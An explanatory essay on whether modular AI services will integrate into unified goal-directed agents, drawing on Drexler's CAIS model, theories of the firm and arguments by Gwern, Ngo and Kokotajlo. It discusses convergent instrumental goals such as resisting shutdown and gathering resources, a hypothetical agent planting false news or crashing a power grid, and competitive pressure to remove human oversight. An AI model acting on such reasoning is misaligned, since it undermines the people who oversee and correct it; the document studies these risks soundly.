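# Why modular AI services might integrate into unified goal-directed systems

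## AI services, agents and the boundaries of firms

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task, meaning one with a limited result and a limit on the time and resources spent on it. A unified agent is a single AI system that chooses its own steps across many kinds of task in pursuit of a goal. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about which of the two will dominate. Some expect a growing collection of services that each do their job on request, and think this would avoid many of the dangers of a single powerful agent. Others expect developers to keep merging services, because merged systems work better or cost less, until a few goal-directed systems do most of the useful work.

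The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about incentives. Economists have studied similar incentives since 1937 by asking why a company makes some of the things it needs and buys the rest. A car company might build its own engines but buy tyres from a supplier, and the "theory of the firm" tries to explain why the firm's boundary falls between the two. An AI developer faces a roughly similar choice when it decides whether to pay for an outside translation service or build translation into its own model.

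### Services and agents

The current use of "service" in this debate comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person or another program, so one service can use several narrower ones. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has returned the translated text. Even this narrow task can benefit from broad knowledge, and Drexler thought that deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could all improve a translation. But optimising the system for both quality and efficiency discourages it from spending computation on anything except translating.

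An AI system told to run a business cannot finish the work with a single output. It has to decide whether to cut prices, write advertisements or look for a cheaper supplier, watch what happens, and decide again. It may translate a letter, but only because doing so helps the business. Such a system is goal-directed, meaning that an observer predicts its behaviour best by assuming that it selects actions for their effect on some outcome, in this case profit. This assumption does little to help predict the output of an AI translation service, which is easier to predict from the client's text.

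The worry about open-ended goals applies even to harmless ones. A system told to keep a business profitable indefinitely will do better if it keeps running, gains money and computing power, and becomes more capable. The same is true of nearly any open-ended goal, so a sufficiently capable system pursuing one has reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. Nick Bostrom called these aims convergent instrumental goals. Drexler accepted the argument for final goals that extend into the indefinite future, but denied that it applies to bounded tasks, because a translation system that sought more computers would be getting worse at translation. He thought some danger would remain in a world of AI services, since the human organisations that use them may pursue money and power as hard as ever.

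In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model, general intelligence is a property of a growing collection of AI services, including services that build new ones. A client can order a stable agent for a limited purpose, just as they can order a translation. This makes the model flexible, but it blurs the distinction between services and agents that the safety argument depends on. Drexler himself wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

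Vojta Kovařík met the same difficulty when he and several collaborators tried to turn the idea into technical research. He reported in *AI Services as a Research Paradigm* (VojtaKovarik, 2020) that they had meant to study one problem in CAIS, but found that they did not know how to define the basic concepts. Their document described a task as a change from a starting state to a desired end state. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that becoming supreme ruler of the world would then count as a task, as would twitching at random. Kovařík answered with the example of building a house that the client will like. A system could ask some routine questions, select a standard design to match the answers and call on other services to build it by the book. He could also imagine a very agent-like approach, presumably one in which the system treats the client's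 eventual satisfaction as the target and searches for whatever brings it about. Both approaches produce a house, but they differ in how the system picks its steps, which a description of the task alone will not reveal.

Drexler claimed that there is "no compelling, practical motivation" for building self-modifying general agents, because services able to produce new services could do the same useful work. This claim concerns only practical value. Drexler expected that people would probably build general agents anyway, out of a long-standing wish to see it done, unless somebody actively prevented it. Kovařík included the claim in a list of hypotheses that deserved formal study. He also asked, without answering, how the effectiveness of narrow-purpose algorithms differs from that of general-purpose ones, and whether we should expect economic pressures towards generality, perhaps even towards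 agent-like systems.

### Why firms exist, and where they stop

Economists before Ronald Coase usually described the economy as coordinated by prices. If workers are worth more in one use than in another, the wage there rises and workers move. Coase pointed out that a worker inside a company moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because the wage there has risen. The economist D. H. Robertson had earlier likened firms to "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why firms exist at all if prices can do the coordinating by themselves.

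His answer was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. One long contract saves the trouble of many short ones, but the further ahead it reaches, the less precisely the buyer can specify what the supplier should do. Employment avoids this problem. The worker accepts the employer's directions within certain limits for an agreed wage, and the contract needs to state only those limits. The employer fills in the details later, when they are known. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding, agreeing, checking and enforcing an exchange between separate parties.

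Coase also asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. His answer was that directing people has costs too, and these internal coordination costs tend to rise as the firm grows. The manager has more transactions to organise, they are spread over more places and differ more in kind, and the manager makes more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful. A firm therefore expands until *I*(*n*), the cost of organising the *n*th transaction inside, equals the smaller of *M*, the cost of using the open market, and *F*, the cost to another firm of organising it.

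Suppose a publisher of technical manuals pays the same for translation whether it employs a translator or hires one by the job. Finding, negotiating with and checking an outside translator adds $10 to each job. Supervising an employee adds $4 to the first job of the week and a little more to each later one, because the supervisor has less attention to spare. The publisher should do jobs in-house until supervising the next one would add $10, and hire outsiders for the rest.

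An invention's effect on the boundary of the firm therefore depends on how it changes both the cost of organising work inside the firm and the cost of using the market. Coase's example was the telephone. He wrote that it would tend to enlarge firms because it lets a manager direct work at a distance, but added in a note that firms would shrink if it cut the cost of using the market by more than it cut the cost of organising. AI agents that can both bargain with outsiders and supervise work inside the firm could likewise move the boundary either way. Coase regarded the boundary itself as a matter of degree, depending on how much direction was involved. In the Lancashire cotton industry of his day, a weaver could rent power and shop-room and get looms and yarn on credit, an arrangement somewhere between employment and independence.

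Coase did not explain how to tell in advance which transactions would be expensive to carry out on the market. In his Nobel prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson (2009) recalled that the idea of transaction costs had acquired a bad name because people could invoke some such cost to explain any arrangement after the fact. To fix this, he insisted that the costs must differ between market and firm, and that the theory must predict which transactions go where.

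His prediction rests on four conditions. People have bounded rationality, which means they try to act sensibly but cannot foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. Some people are opportunistic and will abandon the spirit of an agreement when enough money is at stake. The future is uncertain, so events arise that the contract does not cover. And one or both parties have made a relationship-specific investment, which loses much of its value if they lose their present partner. These conditions allow what economists call hold-up. For example, a hospital might rebuild its record system around one supplier's transcription software. If a new privacy rule then requires changes that the contract does not mention, the supplier can charge a high price for them, and the hospital will probably pay because switching suppliers would cost more.

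The conditions cause trouble only in combination. If the parties had perfect foresight, the contract would have covered the new rule. A supplier that reliably acted in good faith would have charged a fair price for the change, and in a world without surprises no change would have been needed. If the hospital had bought something generic, it could have switched suppliers. Williamson therefore expected ordinary market contracts to work well for generic goods, and expected doing the work within a single firm to become the better option as the two sides grow more dependent on each other and the possible disturbances grow larger.

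Corporate software offers some evidence. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), which applies this literature to AI coding tools, reports broad empirical support for the prediction that companies should develop highly firm-specific applications themselves and buy generic ones. The pattern varies with how hard performance is to measure, how unsettled the technology is and how mature the vendor market is. The first two factors matter considerably for AI.

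Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart noticed that the argument did not explain why a buyer who fears a supplier's opportunism would gain by buying the supplier's company. The supplier's former owner becomes an employee, presumably just as self-interested as before. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), they answered that the purchase changes who decides matters the contract leaves out. For example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, which then sells better than expected. The publisher wants another print run, but the contract makes no provision for one, so whoever owns the press decides. An owner's right to decide how an asset is used where the contract has no provision is called a residual control right.

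On this view, a firm consists of the assets it owns, and job titles matter little. Grossman and Hart compared insurance agents who are employees with agents who are independent. Both may earn commission. The important difference is that only the independent agent owns the client list. If the insurance company owned the list and all the other important assets of its "independent" agents, it would be as integrated as a company with a salaried sales force.

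Grossman and Hart's argument also explains why mergers can do harm. When one firm buys another, the manager of the acquired firm loses control over its assets, and with it some of the incentive to put in effort that no contract could have specified. A promise by the buyer to intervene only where that helps is worth little, because the rights in question are those that nobody could write down in advance. A purchase makes sense when the buyer's management gains more productivity from control than the seller's management loses. So even where Williamson's conditions suggest that market contracts are likely to fail, ownership may fail too.

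These theories were built around owners, managers and workers, and they are vague on at least one matter that AI raises. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that an AI system's output is often something an organisation might act on, and that someone may later have to defend that action. When one firm supplies the model, another directs it and a third acts on the result, comparing contracting costs does not settle who should answer for a mistake. A company might keep a function in-house for that reason alone, even if buying it were cheaper.

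### What makes a system modular

How tightly a set of services depend on each other is a separate matter from whether one firm owns them. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962), who worked on both organisations and artificial intelligence, described nearly decomposable systems, in which the links within each part are strong and the links between parts are weak but not negligible. Here, a modular system means one with this structure.

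Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within each room will have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the temperature will be about the same throughout the building.

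The heat flows can be written as a table of numbers, in which *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. If cubicles in the same room are listed next to each other, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or less than some small ε. In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others, while in the long run it depends only on their aggregate condition. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to track the building's temperature over the long run.

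Companies have some of this structure, since people usually deal more with colleagues in their own department than with those in other departments. A translation service that other programs reach only through a fixed interface has it to a high degree. The calling program sends and receives text, and the developer can replace the whole translation model without changing anything else. Simon explained the pattern in human organisations partly by the fact that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time, which limits how many others they can work with closely. This limit will constrain software less if it can handle many exchanges at once.

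Simon also used a story about two watchmakers to explain why complex things so often come in modules. Both make watches of about a thousand parts, and both have to stop whenever a customer telephones. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and so on, for 111 assemblies per watch. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Hora finishes a subassembly without stopping about nine times in ten, while Tempus finishes a watch in 44 attempts out of a million. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

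The story gives a good reason to build from modules but a much weaker reason to keep them, because it is about assembly under interruption and the finished watches are equally good. An engineer who already has a working chain of AI services might still gain by fusing them, since the services are no longer needed as stable intermediate stages.

### Three kinds of integration

"Integration" can mean several things in this debate, and arguments that are sound for one meaning often fail for another. Common ownership means one firm owns and controls several services. Technical integration means one model performs several functions, or developers train the parts together. Unified agency means the whole system pursues one set of goals.

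A product that translates telephone calls might use three services. One turns the caller's speech into text, another translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud. At first, a different company owns each service and sells it by the minute.

If one company bought the other two and left the software alone, the three programs would go on exchanging text through the same interfaces, and a caller would notice no change. The programs would have a common owner without being technically integrated, and no part of the system would pursue a goal beyond handling the next sentence. In Coase's terms, the purchase would count as integration only if the companies had previously traded with each other. He used "combination" for the broader case in which one entrepreneur takes over what several had organised.

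The three companies might instead stay separate and agree to train their programs jointly on recordings of finished calls, so that each part adapts to the others. This is end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole chain of functions together on the final result. Each company would still own its part, and the product would still stop after translating a call. But the parts would no longer be as independent as Simon's thick-walled rooms, because none would work nearly as well with parts it wasn't trained with. The companies would also have made the kind of relationship-specific investment that worried Williamson.

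A client could also hire separately owned and separately trained services through an orchestrator, a system that splits a task, assigns the pieces to services and assembles the results. Suppose the client tells the orchestrator to win customers in Japan and keep winning them. It chooses whom to call and what to offer, drops a transcription service that gets names wrong, and changes its approach when sales fall. The combined system now pursues a goal, although no companies or models have merged. Drexler made the converse point that services could be seamlessly integrated without behaving, individually or together, as one agent. He also thought that agent-like behaviour might emerge from interactions among services that nobody designed as an agent, and said the conditions for avoiding it needed further study.

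The theory of the firm directly addresses only common ownership. Coase compared the costs of exchange with the costs of direction by an entrepreneur, and Grossman and Hart defined integration by who owns the assets. They assumed that a change of owner does not by itself make anything newly observable or any contract cheaper to write. Joint training may well change what one part of a system can learn from another, so Grossman and Hart's results do not automatically apply to it.

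Coase's reasoning may still offer a useful analogy, since it only requires comparing the overhead of two arrangements and so applies to software as well as companies. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies his question inside a single AI system, where modules compete for resources. Running that competition takes computation, because the system has to collect signals of demand, evaluate performance and update the allocation. If every parameter were a separate module, this overhead would cancel the benefit, which explains a design with five modules rather than fifty.

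Williamson's conditions apply less well to AI services. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) traces the foundations of organisation theory to governance costs that arise from human incentives and human information, and leaves open how AI will affect the boundary of the firm. Two modules inside one developer's system have no separate bank accounts and sign no contracts. A hold-up problem can arise between them only if their interests conflict, which depends on how the developer trained them.

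## The case that services stay modular

Drexler's case against merging starts with the claim that nothing people want from AI calls for a unified agent. They want systems that drive cars, design spacecraft, care for patients and prove theorems, and they judge a system by how well it does the job and how much time, money and effort it takes to get it. He thought military and economic competition would push developers towards whatever met these demands most easily.

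Drexler argued that doing everything on the list does not require any single service to be general, since no service needs every ability. A theorem prover, for example, has no use for driving skills. Customers as a group will keep asking for things that no existing system can do, so there must be a way to supply new abilities on demand. A unified agent would learn them itself. In CAIS, development services instead build new systems, without having to modify themselves. Some find out what the customer wants, some design and build a system to provide it, and others test the system and upgrade it after release.

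Drexler made a similar argument against the expectation that a self-improving agent would outrun everyone else. He argued that AI research divides into loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, developing benchmarks and designing chips, none of which requires universal competence. Any system capable of improving itself could also do these tasks for its developers, and its less capable predecessors would already have been doing some of them. Drexler could not see what developers would gain by putting the whole process inside one agent.

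An agent that learns only from its own experience learns slowly. Drexler's example was self-driving cars, whose makers can collect experience from every vehicle and use it to train the next version of the software. A fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time, and each car bears 1/*N* of the cost of training. If each car drives for an hour a day, a fleet of 100,000 collects as much experience in a day as one car would in about 274 years. The manufacturer can also test each new version before release. This favours separating the system that learns from the systems that act. But it also favours whichever company has the most cars, so it is an argument for common ownership as well as against self-modifying agents.

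### One agent or many specialists

Drexler thought a single agent only seems simpler than a thousand services plus the machinery to connect them. An agent that designs and runs a chemical plant must contain parts that do chemistry and accounting, and some means of passing the relevant results between them. Calling the system an agent hides these parts but doesn't remove them. Whatever integrates them inside the agent could presumably integrate separate services just as well, and another service could coordinate the others and give the customer a single point of contact.

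This argument alone does not favor modular services over unified systems. If both designs can use the same mechanisms, the choice depends on which is cheaper to build and which works better. Drexler expects services to do better on both, and his reasons mostly concern training.

When Drexler wrote, end-to-end training had produced impressive results in game playing, locomotion and neural network design. He accepted that it worked well within a single task, such as translating a telephone call, where speech goes in, translated speech comes out, and the developer can score the result. He doubted that it would extend to a system that had to hold witty conversations, drive a car and do AI research. Each of these has its own inputs, outputs and standard of success, so there are many "ends" to train towards. Researchers were struggling to transfer learning even across similar games, and Drexler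 questioned whether learning radically different tasks together would offer a compelling advantage.

He also thought that components trained in depth on their own subject would make the larger system more reliable. Children seldom chase balls into roads, so a system that learned only from driving might never learn to expect it. They often chase balls in playgrounds, and a separate model of human behaviour could supply that knowledge to the car and to many other products. A system for theoretical physics would do better to use a mathematics system than to learn the mathematics again from scratch. These examples show that a driving system needs to learn from more than driving, but they are weaker evidence for separate components, because one large model trained on both roads and playgrounds might have the same knowledge.

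Companies divide their knowledge in a similar way. A chemical manufacturer employs organic chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers who trained separately and at the same time. This works because most of what each knows has little bearing on what the others know. Drexler attributed this only partly to the limits of the human brain. He pointed to a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, which contained thousands of small networks called experts and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to several of them. The experts began with the same design, but during training they specialised in peculiar features of grammar and meaning that nobody had assigned to them.

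Mixture-of-experts models are good evidence that dividing labour helps machines too. However, their experts are trained together inside one model, and an expert in a narrow point of English syntax would be hard to sell separately. Components can therefore stay specialised even in a highly integrated system.

### Drexler's replies to Shah

Rohin Shah thought that integrated systems would eventually beat modular ones at any task, citing the gains from end-to-end training. In emails that Shah later published, Drexler replied that the narrow systems of the day gave a misleading impression because their services formed chains. Every part of a chain affects the final result, so training the parts together can improve all of them. Drexler argued that the services behind a broad range of abilities would instead form a network much wider than it is deep, and that most of them would rarely work on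 the same job.

Drexler expected direct links between subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning to be sparse. He thought this followed from the tasks themselves and would hold for machines as much as for people. In Simon's terms, the subjects would form a nearly decomposable system. Shah suspected that human limits explained the sparsity, but did not know how to argue the point further. A reader of the exchange proposed connecting the internal layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, and seeing how strong the connections become in training. If they become strong, one network has probably learned something useful to the other.

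Where links between services matter, Drexler thought developers could provide them without building a unified agent. Services could communicate through vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode what a network has extracted from its input. Developers could also jointly fine-tune services that often work together, training them further as a unit. A coordinating system could find the right service for each task by placing tasks and services in the same mathematical space.

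Drexler's 2019 report explains how this matching might work. A network turns the request into a vector *q*, and each service has a vector *k* that represents what it can do. The system then compares them by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, and close to 0 for most pairs of random vectors in high-dimensional space. In a two-dimensional example, a request to translate a contract might have the vector (0.8, 0.6), a legal translation service (0.6, 0.8) and a route planner (−0.6, 0.8). The request scores 0.96 with the translation service and 0 with the route planner, so the system sends it to the translation service. Real systems use tens to thousands of dimensions, and online shops were already using the technique to match customers' searches to products. Drexler pictured services as tiles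 covering the space of possible tasks, with large tiles for broad services and gaps where nobody has built a service yet.

Matching of this kind does not change the services, but joint fine-tuning is a form of technical integration, like the joint training of the telephone translation services. Suppose the speech recogniser in that product passes the translator a vector that encodes the caller's tone of voice as well as the words. The translations improve, but another company's translator cannot use the vector.

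Drexler suggested joint fine-tuning for systems that perform often-repeated tasks, and these systems presumably include many of the most valuable services. He therefore concedes in his reply that some services will lose part of the independence that made them modular.

### Why optimisation might keep systems narrow

People who worry about advanced AI often assume that stronger optimisation makes a system more capable in general and so more dangerous. Drexler thought the opposite was true of bounded tasks. A racing car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, because fitting a machine closely to one purpose makes it worse at others. He expected the same of AI systems if their developers count the cost of computation and of side effects. One simple way to write such a developer's objective is

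score = *Q* − *λC* − *μE*

where *Q* is the quality of the work, *C* is the computation used, *E* is the unintended effect on people, and *λ* and *μ* set how much the last two count. The ability to plan a driving route adds nothing to *Q* in a translation system, but it takes up capacity and so raises *C*. The system with the best score will not have it. A developer who wants an especially narrow system can set *λ* higher than the real price of computation would justify.

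Drexler applied similar reasoning to abilities that a system needs but can get elsewhere. He argued that if a system has access to an efficient outside resource during training, and the developer penalises wasted capacity, the system will not develop its own version. Coase gave much the same explanation for why firms buy in work.

The calculation assumes that the developer optimises a separate system for each task. A company that sells both translation and route planning will compare the cost of two specialised systems with that of one system that does both, and the shared system may be cheaper if the tasks require much of the same knowledge. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. That may be true of the most efficient possible translator, but customers could still get their translations from a general model because somebody has already paid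 to train it.

### Who makes the strategic decisions

Even if services stay specialised, competition might force people to put an AI system in charge of them. Drexler accepted this for decisions where speed is critical. Computers already outperformed people at guiding missiles and trading shares within fractions of a second, and an army or bank that insisted on human control of these tasks could lose to one that did not.

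Drexler argued that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Under time pressure, the person could quickly scan the options and pick one by instinct. People can also make strategic choices in advance that allow a fast response later. American planners, for example, have revised nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for an almost immediate counterstrike. Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless forced out, because handing it over would bring growing risks and little benefit.

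This seems plausible for a president or a chief executive choosing among a few large plans. It is less convincing for the many smaller decisions, such as which suppliers to drop or which customers to pursue. A company might make hundreds of these a week and gain something from each hour saved. Drexler also allowed that human-approved strategies could give AI systems great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. An owner who picks "maximise our market share over five years" may well be creating a goal-directed system, even though a human made the choice.

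### What Drexler predicted and what he recommended

Drexler (2019) called the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. He described researchers at the time as building systems for particular tasks and using similar systems to automate more of their own work. He expected this process to scale, without any sudden break in technology, to services that together surpass people at practically everything.

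Drexler also recommends that developers deliberately keep AI services modular, and that safety guidelines include this advice. He regarded the overlap between this recommendation and his forecast as fortunate, because people adopt a safety measure more readily when it does not slow them down. But he did not always distinguish the forecast from the recommendation. Drexler's 2019 report states that broad services "will (or readily could)" come before highly capable general agents. The distinction matters because the forecast fails if merging services turns out to be profitable. The recommendation might still hold, but following it would then cost developers money. Drexler listed the incentives to pursue other paths, and to violate safety guidelines, among topics that needed further study.

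He accepted that services able to build almost anything could also build dangerous agents. He described one such agent with full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then plant false news or crash a power grid to make sure they do. But he claimed that such agents would arrive in a world that already had, or easily could have, very capable services, including ones that help with security. The order of events therefore matters to his case, as does the lack of any great advantage to merging.

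### The view after large language models

A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Drexler had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but later language models were a single general technology that could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) reviewed his report section by section. He thought that the report's abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology looked nothing like what he had anticipated.

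Language models most weakened his argument about complexity. He had said that it would be hard to compress many functions into one system, and language models suggested a way to do it. He judged that they undercut the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also wrote that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones, and suspected that inertia and bragging rights explained much of the appeal of unified agents.

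Drexler kept the claim that general models end up doing specialised work. Developers fine-tune them for particular fields, users prompt them for specific jobs, and the result is often cheaper and more reliable. He cited *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, a 2023 paper which found that much smaller models trained for one task could outperform large language models at it. However, the small models learned from explanations written by a large model, so training them still depended on a general model.

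In 2019 Drexler expected many distinct systems, each with its own abilities. By 2023 he thought one model might fill the roles of translator, programmer and critic, so he was now arguing against unified agency in systems that already had a good deal of technical integration. However, he expected the leading products to combine several models even for language tasks, with the most versatile models interpreting what people want and coordinating the rest. He thought these products would come to function much like well-behaved general agents, but with more diffuse and limited goals. That difference might be hard to detect from outside.

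Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later newsletter article that draws together twenty-seven others, treats intelligence as a resource that people can direct. It proposes an "agency architecture" modelled on how human institutions carry out large projects. Competing AI models propose plans, other models criticise them, and people choose one. Specialised systems, each with a fixed budget and limited authority, then carry out parts of the plan, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise it. Drexler compares this to the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which no one person understood everything. He reports that systems with several components have become dominant and that orchestration has become central, and he takes both developments as support for his approach.

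In the same article he granted that unified agents "may be developed", and he presented his work as conditional analysis, which assumes a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require. "Predictions and odds are for spectators," he wrote. This retreats, at least in emphasis, from the mostly descriptive model of 2019. A workable design can still lose to a more profitable one. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his recent writing, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored.

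### Barak's intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) offered a way to separate intelligence from agency even when one very large model supplies most of the intelligence. He compared intelligence to physical strength. Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300 kg yoke 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. If strength is measured by the load moved, it belongs to the whole system, and the forklift needs no aims of its own.

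Barak thought that language models could do the same for thinking. A model that predicts how a text continues can in principle solve any problem that someone can put in digital form. He imagined giving a future model a year's worth of physics papers and asking it to predict the next one. The model would have to be very capable to do this well, but it would remain a general problem-solver that anyone could use. The user might be a person or an AI agent that a developer has made from the same model by fine-tuning or prompting. Barak did not expect people to get the same economic benefits without such agents.

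Barak located most of the intelligence in the passive model because of how models are trained. A developer cannot make trillions of small adjustments to a model if each one has to wait for the model to act in the world and receive a reward. Predicting existing text provides feedback much faster. He therefore described a share-trading agent built on GPT-4 as thin layers of adaptation added to a forklift, GPT-4 itself, which accounts for 99.9% of the computation. Since many other agents can use the same model, he thought a world of many agents with competing objectives was more likely than one with a single dominant agent, though he added that it might not be any safer.

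The 99.9% figure applies to the period from 2018 to 2023. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers improved their models in those years mainly by scaling up text prediction, by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. They have since turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The essay calls this method extremely inefficient, which fits Barak's point about slow feedback, but developers use it on a large scale anyway. One base model can still serve many agents, but its developer may now have trained it extensively on earning rewards before any of them use it, which makes it harder to describe the model as a forklift waiting for a driver.

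## The case that unified agents win

Drexler's services and Barak's forklift both leave someone else to decide what to do with the output. Critics doubt this would last. Some expect competition to remove the person who decides. Others expect it to remove the boundaries between services, which needs a separate argument.

The oldest of these arguments was a reply to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver who is free to ignore it. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Nearly all software keeps the two steps separate, so he thought programmers could choose to build tools.

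In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first written in 2016 and expanded since, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that customers would choose agents over tools, because people want to be at their destination rather than just have good directions to it. He also thought that agents would end up more intelligent than tools and quicker to act.

### The price of keeping a person in the loop

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the slowest part of a process. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time that a decision takes, then however fast everything else becomes,

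maximum speed-up = 1/*h*

A trading firm whose human overseer causes half the delay can therefore never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

The delay from human approval matters more as AI systems get faster. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to prepare a bid for a contract, and a manager takes one minute to approve it. Removing the manager saves one minute in eleven. If a new system prepares the same bid in six seconds, the manager accounts for 60 of the 66 seconds, and removing them makes the process eleven times as fast. Gwern thought that gains like this could justify replacing a person with an AI system that was worse in many other respects.

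His best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the program was doing most of the playing, and even people who were not grandmasters added a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now mostly help by preparing openings for the program.

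Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, applied similar reasoning to chief executives. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice, or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. Ngo expected the narrow systems to consolidate at that point into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, possibly with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

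Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, made the most sweeping version of the claim in 2021. He predicted that once developers can build human-level AI agents, the agents will beat teams of people and AI tools in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. Better tools won't give the human team an advantage, because the agents can use them too. On this view, a team that includes a person stays competitive only if the person doesn't interfere. Kokotajlo compared the person to a rider, who helps steer a dirt bike by shifting their weight but is dead weight in more powerful vehicles except when getting in and out.

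Chess is unusually well suited to removing people because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so nobody needs to ask the human player what the program should aim for. A firm that designs hospitals has to find out what doctors and patients want, and Drexler argued that human oversight adds value to design work because finding this out is part of the job. The firm may also need somebody who can answer for its decisions. These are reasons to keep people to set aims and accept responsibility, but they are much weaker reasons to keep people to approve each step.

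Drexler himself made roughly this distinction. A person who takes part in a process may delay it, but a person who sets its objectives or monitors it from outside need not. However, he was writing about basic AI research, and he acknowledged that applications that act directly on the world raise different concerns. Trading is one such application. Gwern pointed to Knight Capital's trading losses as the kind of accident to expect when competition keeps people out of the loop, because they struggle to find the problem and intervene while the losses mount. A human monitor may therefore be of little use in an emergency, even though monitoring doesn't slow normal operation.

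Gwern accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents. He claimed only that "the pressure will always be there", which is more modest than Kokotajlo's claim and easier to believe. The strength of that pressure will depend on the task, since a minute's delay can ruin a trade but hardly matters when planning a hospital.

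The argument also counts more against Karnofsky's tools than against Drexler's services, because services can act on their own. A self-driving car in Drexler's model, for example, brakes without human approval. Removing the manager from the bidding process doesn't determine whether one model prepares and submits the bid or six services do so under an orchestrator, or who owns the services. Amdahl's law supports autonomy, but it would support merging the services only if passing work between them were also slow.

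### Systems that choose what to learn from

Gwern's second argument, which he thought more important, is that the abilities that make a system good at acting also make it better at learning and drawing conclusions, so tools would fall behind agents even at answering questions. A tool gives its best guess from the data it receives, while an agent can also choose which data to look at, how long to think, what to store and which experiment to run next.

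The advantage can be very large in simple cases. Suppose a researcher wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a fraction ε of the possible range, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. With doses picked at random, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the researcher instead always tests the middle of the range that remains, each test halves the uncertainty, so the number needed is about

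log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε)

For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that means ten tests instead of roughly a thousand. Gwern cited a theoretical result of this form for a toy problem. Real problems rarely divide so neatly, but he noted that medical trials which adapt to their results can often stop early too.

Choosing actions also exposes a system to situations that its teachers avoid. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in those games. Gwern thought a model trained only on human experts could have large gaps, since experts don't make the worst mistakes and so leave no record of how to recover from them.

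Gwern used "action" very broadly, to cover moving a robot's arm, choosing which examples to train on, setting the learning rate, designing the network itself, and attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A translation service can use attention throughout and still stop once it has translated the sentence. Many of his examples therefore describe better ways to build a bounded service.

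Drexler cited some of the same research, on using reinforcement learning to design neural networks, as evidence that reinforcement learning need not produce agents. In his model, a development service could choose the training data and run the experiments, then deliver a finished translator that does neither. This division works less well if the job keeps changing, or if the useful experiments can be run only while doing the job. For example, a system that negotiates with suppliers may have to make an offer to find out how a particular supplier responds.

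Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can match a tool by declining to act and only answering questions, and it can do better where acting helps. This holds if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough future for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses.

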